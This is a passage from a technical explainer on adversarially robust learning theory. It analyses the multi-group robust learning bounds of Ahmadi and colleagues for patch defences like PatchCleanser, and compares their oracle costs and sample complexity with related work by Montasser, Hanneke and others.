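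The term ε/q makes the guarantee weaker for rare groups. The proof estimates, to within ε, how often a new example both belongs to the group and fools the classifier, then divides by q to get the loss within the group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, at most 2% of all examples can be failures from that group, so an uncertainty of ε = 0.01 covers half of the possible range and adds 0.5 to the bound. Even if OPT_max were zero, the theorem would guarantee only that the robust loss on this group is at most 53%.

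The bound is even weaker in the driving example. If every second of the ten-minute video is a group, there are 600 groups, and with ε = 0.01 the added error is 6. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. (The theorems also assume that examples are independent, which adjacent frames are not.) A smaller ε reduces the added error, but getting it down to 0.05 for the 2% group requires ε = 0.001. That takes about a million times as much data, because the sample size in Theorem 13 grows as 1/ε⁶.

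Part of this penalty comes from the proof method. A group with share q supplies about qm of the m training examples, and sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Applying the standard convergence bound within each group therefore gives an added error of about ε/√q, up to constants and a logarithmic factor for the number of groups. For the 2% group this is roughly 0.07 instead of 0.5, and for a group with a share of 1/600, roughly 0.24 instead of 6.

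### The cost, and a cheaper version

With ten groups, PatchCleanser's 666 versions and ε = 0.1, the outer loop needs 2,073 rounds and the inner loop 23,405. Their product is about 48.5 million ERM calls, about 2,300 times as many as for a single population. Nearly all of that increase comes from rerunning the whole inner algorithm in every outer round. The number of groups has little effect because the total grows only logarithmically with it. Going from ten groups to 600 makes the total less than three times as large.

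This nesting turns out to be unnecessary. A learner can keep one loop and update both the version weights and the group weights after every ERM call, using each group's weighted error in that call for the group update. In the single-population proof, the inequality that limits how often the base hypotheses err on an example's worst version holds for each example on its own, whatever weight its group carries. The ERM oracle keeps the weighted average of the group errors at or below OPT_max in every round. After T rounds, the share of base hypotheses that err on an example's worst version, averaged over any one group, is therefore at most

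$$\text{OPT}_{\max} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln g}{T}}.$$

A single majority vote at most doubles this. To reach 2(OPT_max + ε) on the training data, it is enough to set

$$T = \frac{4\big(\sqrt{\ln k} + \sqrt{\ln g}\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is about 6,600 calls for the same ten groups, or roughly one seven-thousandth of the published number. (The single-population theorem asks for more, 20,800, because it allows a total excess of only ε, on new data, where this bound allows 2ε on the training sample.) The final vote also has far fewer members, so the sample size grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε⁶.

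## How do the results compare with other work on robust and multi-group learning?

Ahmadi and colleagues' bound of 2·OPT + ε is weaker than the best known bound for robust learning, and their learner needs more data to reach it. But the learner works in the agnostic setting using only plain ERM.

Much of the related theory starts from *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019), which used a robust ERM oracle. The same three researchers replaced that oracle with an ordinary learner in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020). In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), they dropped the assumption that the learner knows the adversary's options. In 2022, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour improved their own earlier bounds for adversaries with a short list of options.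 *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) then reduced the amount of data needed to that of ordinary learning, or close to it.

In the table, d is the VC dimension of H and m is the number of training examples. The dual VC dimension d* is the VC dimension after classifiers and inputs swap roles, so that each input is a function that labels classifiers. It is always below $2^{d+1}$, and for linear classifiers it is of the same order as d. The Littlestone dimension ℓ is the number of mistakes a worst-case sequence of examples can force on the best online learner. The last two columns give orders of magnitude, and the data column omits δ and most logarithmic factors.

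| Work | Setting | Oracle | Robust loss | Oracle calls | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues | agnostic, at most k versions | plain ERM | 2·OPT + ε | ln k/ε² | d(ln k)²/ε⁴ |
| Attias and colleagues (2022) | agnostic, at most k versions | robust ERM | OPT + ε | 1 | d ln k/ε² |
| Montasser and colleagues (2019) | agnostic, any list | robust ERM | OPT + ε | $m^d$ | d·d*/ε² |
| Montasser and colleagues (2020) | realizable, at most k versions | any non-robust learner | ε | (ln m + ln k)² | d·d*²/ε |
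| Montasser and colleagues (2021), simple method | agnostic, unknown list | attack oracle | 2·OPT + ε | m² | ℓ/ε² |
| Montasser and colleagues (2021), second method | agnostic, unknown list | attack oracle | OPT + ε | at least $2^m$ℓ | d·d*²/ε² |
| Montasser (2026) | agnostic, any list | robust ERM | OPT + ε | d* ln m | d/ε² |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) | agnostic, any list | robust ERM | OPT + ε | $2^m$ in the exact version | d/ε² |

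### Why a robust learner may have to leave the class

The 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues shows that every class H of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that in some cases the learner must output a classifier from outside H. Their example of such a case has 3n inputs, all labeled positive, and no two inputs share a version. For each choice of n inputs, H contains a classifier that labels everything positive except one version of each chosen input. No two classifiers label the same version negative, so the VC dimension of H is at most 1.

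The data come from only 2n of the 3n inputs, and the learner is not told which. The classifier that fails on exactly the other n has zero robust loss. But n examples are not enough to distinguish the remaining inputs that can occur from the n that cannot. Every classifier in H fails on n inputs, so the learner has to guess which n to fail on, and its expected robust loss is at least 25%. By combining such classes for every n, the researchers obtain a single class, still of VC dimension 1, for which no amount of data is enough.

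Each version is misclassified by at most one classifier, so a majority vote of any three is correct on every version of every input.

This counterexample needs very long lists, because an input needs a separate version for each classifier that fails on it. With PatchCleanser's 666 versions, the construction defeats only learners that see at most four examples. When lists have at most k versions, robust ERM can find a good classifier in H with an amount of data that grows as ln k. Ahmadi and colleagues vote because repeated ERM calls give them many classifiers and the certificate needs a single one, not because the impossibility result forces them to.

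### Weaker learners and unknown lists

In the realizable setting, a single plain ERM call on all versions of the examples is enough. The 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues makes a weaker assumption than access to ERM. Its oracle can be any learner with low average error, which could still get one version of every example wrong.

They fix this with two nested rounds of boosting. The inner loop takes a small set of training examples and calls the learner repeatedly on all their versions, with more weight on those it has misclassified, until a vote of the resulting classifiers is right on every version. The outer loop does the same for the full training set, using the inner loop's votes as its classifiers. The number of rounds in each loop is logarithmic in the number of versions, which gives O(log² k) calls when m is fixed. The amount of data needed does not depend on k.

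The researchers also prove that at least order log k calls are sometimes necessary. This lower bound applies to reductions that must work with any non-robust learner, so it does not show that the ln k in Ahmadi and colleagues' number of ERM calls is necessary. The boosting method doesn't carry over directly to the agnostic setting, because it would put more and more weight on examples that no classifier in H can get right.

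In the 2021 setting, the learner can query a perfect attack oracle but has no list of versions. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is robust on that example or returns a version that the classifier misclassifies. The simpler agnostic method of Montasser and colleagues is a form of weighted majority voting and has the same 2·OPT + ε guarantee as Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm.

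The factor of 2 has a similar cause. For a finite class, the learner gives every classifier a weight and predicts by weighted vote. Whenever the oracle finds a version of an example that the vote misclassifies, the learner reduces the weight of every classifier that erred on it. Those classifiers held at least half the total weight, so the total falls by at least a fixed proportion each time. The best classifier loses weight only on examples where it is not robust. Comparing the two rates shows that the vote fails at most about twice as often as the best classifier, plus a term that depends on the size of the class.

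The 2021 bounds depend on the Littlestone dimension because the learner doesn't know the lists. This dimension is about log₂ n for n thresholds on a line, so it is infinite for the class of all thresholds, and the bounds give no guarantee for that class. Ahmadi and colleagues' theorem covers it, but their learner needs the lists.

### Does plain ERM have to cost a factor of 2?

The agnostic theorem from 2019 gives a guarantee of OPT + ε. Its learner uses robust ERM to find the largest set of training examples on which some classifier in H is perfectly robust, and discards the rest. It then boosts on the examples it kept until a vote of the resulting classifiers is correct on every version of each one. The vote can fail only on the discarded examples, and the fraction discarded equals the lowest robust loss that any classifier in H achieves on the sample.

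The factor of 2 is therefore not statistically necessary. But the first step of this proof uses the robust ERM oracle that Ahmadi and colleagues want to avoid, so the theorem does not show whether the factor is necessary for a learner with plain ERM.

With two labels, Hanneke and Shaeiri find a fixed majority threshold "too crude" for the agnostic setting, so they use held-out data to choose the share of votes needed for a positive label. Ahmadi and colleagues do not choose the threshold this way, but the method also works for their base hypotheses.

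Let $f_s$ be the classifier that labels a version positive if at least s of the T base hypotheses do, and let $L_i$ be the number of base hypotheses that err on the worst version of example i.

- If the example is positive, its worst version gets T − $L_i$ positive votes, so $f_s$ fails exactly when s is larger than that.
- If the example is negative, its worst version gets $L_i$ positive votes, so $f_s$ fails exactly when s is at most $L_i$.

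In both cases, exactly $L_i$ of the T possible thresholds fail on the example. The average robust loss over all thresholds is therefore the quantity that the regret bound already controls:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} \text{robust loss}_S(f_s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_i}{T} \le \text{OPT}_S + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

At least one threshold does no worse than the average, and the learner can find it on the training sample without another ERM call. Using that threshold gives a single fixed classifier. Votes with other thresholds have a VC dimension of the same order as majority votes, so the same order of data is enough to achieve OPT + ε on new examples.

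In the ring of 101 examples, 51 of the 101 classifiers err on each example, so the majority vote is always wrong. A very low threshold labels everything positive, and a very high one labels everything negative. The better of the two fails on at most 50 examples (49.5%), which is below the OPT of 50.5%.

This argument does not extend to defences with many labels, such as PatchCleanser on ImageNet. Suppose two images have different labels but share a masked version, like the 30 and 50 signs with their digits covered. Every classifier fails on at least one of them. If we draw a line between each such pair, the images a classifier fails on must form a set that includes at least one end of every line. When H contains every possible labelling, OPT is the size of the smallest such set divided by the number of images. Finding this set is the vertex cover problem, and with enough labels the lines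 can form any graph.

Plain ERM is trivial for this class, since it gives each version the label with the most weight. But if the unique games conjecture is true and P differs from NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish graphs whose smallest cover has just over half of the points from graphs whose smallest cover has nearly all of them. An efficient learner that guaranteed 1.9·OPT + 0.01 for any number of labels could distinguish them, so under those assumptions the factor of 2 is the best an efficient method can guarantee in general. With two labels, every line joins a positive image to a negative one, and the smallest cover of such a graph is easy to find.

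### What a robust ERM oracle saves

Attias and colleagues need a single call to robust ERM and data of order d ln k/ε². For PatchCleanser's list and ε = 0.1, the bound of Ahmadi and colleagues is larger by a factor of T ln T, about 207,000, ignoring unknown constants. It is larger because Ahmadi and colleagues choose from all the votes that T = 20,800 classifiers can form, while Attias and colleagues choose one classifier from H. Both are upper bounds, so the real difference in data may be much smaller.

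The 2026 papers remove even the ln k. Montasser trains a robust ERM classifier on each of many random resamples of the training data and takes a majority vote, a standard technique called bagging. As in the 2019 counterexample, the vote helps because when classifiers fail on different versions of an example, the majority can still be right on all of them. Montasser proves that about d* calls are enough in the realizable setting, and that for some classes fewer than d* are not enough, however much data the learner has.

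Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability one half instead of resampling. Their bounds match the known lower bounds for ordinary learning up to constants, so in the worst case robustness requires no more data than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor. The result does not extend to computation, since their exact algorithm trains on every subset of the examples.

Both papers assume a robust ERM oracle. In the realizable setting, the inner loop of the 2020 reduction implements such an oracle using any non-robust learner, including plain ERM. Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), includes that reduction. Montasser's 2026 paper cites Ahmadi and colleagues among the works that use another oracle to implement robust ERM, and argues that bagging improves such results.

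In the agnostic setting, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues only partly follows Montasser's. Montasser's algorithm first finds the largest set of examples on which one classifier in H is robust. The majority vote of Ahmadi and colleagues may fail on twice as many examples as necessary. H may also contain no single classifier that is robust on all the examples the vote gets right, so a bound on the amount of data needed based on the VC dimension of H does not carry over directly.

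### Stronger benchmarks for groups

Rothblum and Yona compare a classifier's loss on each group with the best loss that any classifier in H achieves on that group alone. OPT_max is a weaker benchmark. Suppose the best robust losses in H on two groups are 40% and 5%. OPT_max is then at least 40%, because no classifier in H does better on the hard group, so a classifier can count as multi-robust with a robust loss of 40% on the easy group too. Rothblum and Yona's benchmark would require about 5% on the easy group. For a single majority vote, the guaranteed bound is 2(OPT_max + ε), which is at least 80% for both groups.

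The algorithm does little to close this gap, because its updates move weight away from the easy group once that group has the lower loss.

Ahmadi and colleagues note that Rothblum and Yona's results do not cover robust loss, and they leave open whether the group bounds in their own paper can be strengthened. No bound can guarantee that a learner matches the best classifier for each group, whatever oracle it has. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one with only signs that read "30" and the other with only signs that read "50", and each "30" sign shares a masked picture with a different "50" sign. A classifier that always answers "30" has zero robust loss on the first group, and one that always answers "50" has zero on the second. But any single classifier fails on at least one sign in each pair, so its robust losses on the two groups add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them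 is 50% or more.

The choice of threshold does help with groups when there are two labels. If the learner draws a random threshold for the votes of the repaired group algorithm, the expected robust loss on every group is at most OPT_max + ε on the training data, even if the adversary sees the threshold before choosing a version. This recovers the full guarantee of Theorem 8. But it does not always give one fixed classifier that meets the bound on every group, because a low threshold favours groups with mostly positive examples and a high one favours groups with mostly negative examples.

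Tosh and Hsu (2021) and Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) also study multi-group learning, with general loss functions that can include robust loss. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, these methods achieve stronger bounds but use group membership to make predictions. Ahmadi and colleagues give two reasons to avoid this. Groups may correspond to protected features, such as race or sex, which a decision system perhaps should not use. Groups may also be the objects to be recognised, such as stop signs, in which case group membership is what the classifier has to predict.

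Knowing the group would solve the problem of the paired speed-limit signs if that information came from a source the attacker could not change, such as a map showing whether the car was in a town. Inferring the group from the masked picture would not help, because the picture is the same for both groups. In the self-driving example, where each group is a stretch of nearby video frames, neither of the authors' reasons applies, because a frame's timestamp is not a protected feature and the car can read it without recognising anything in the image.
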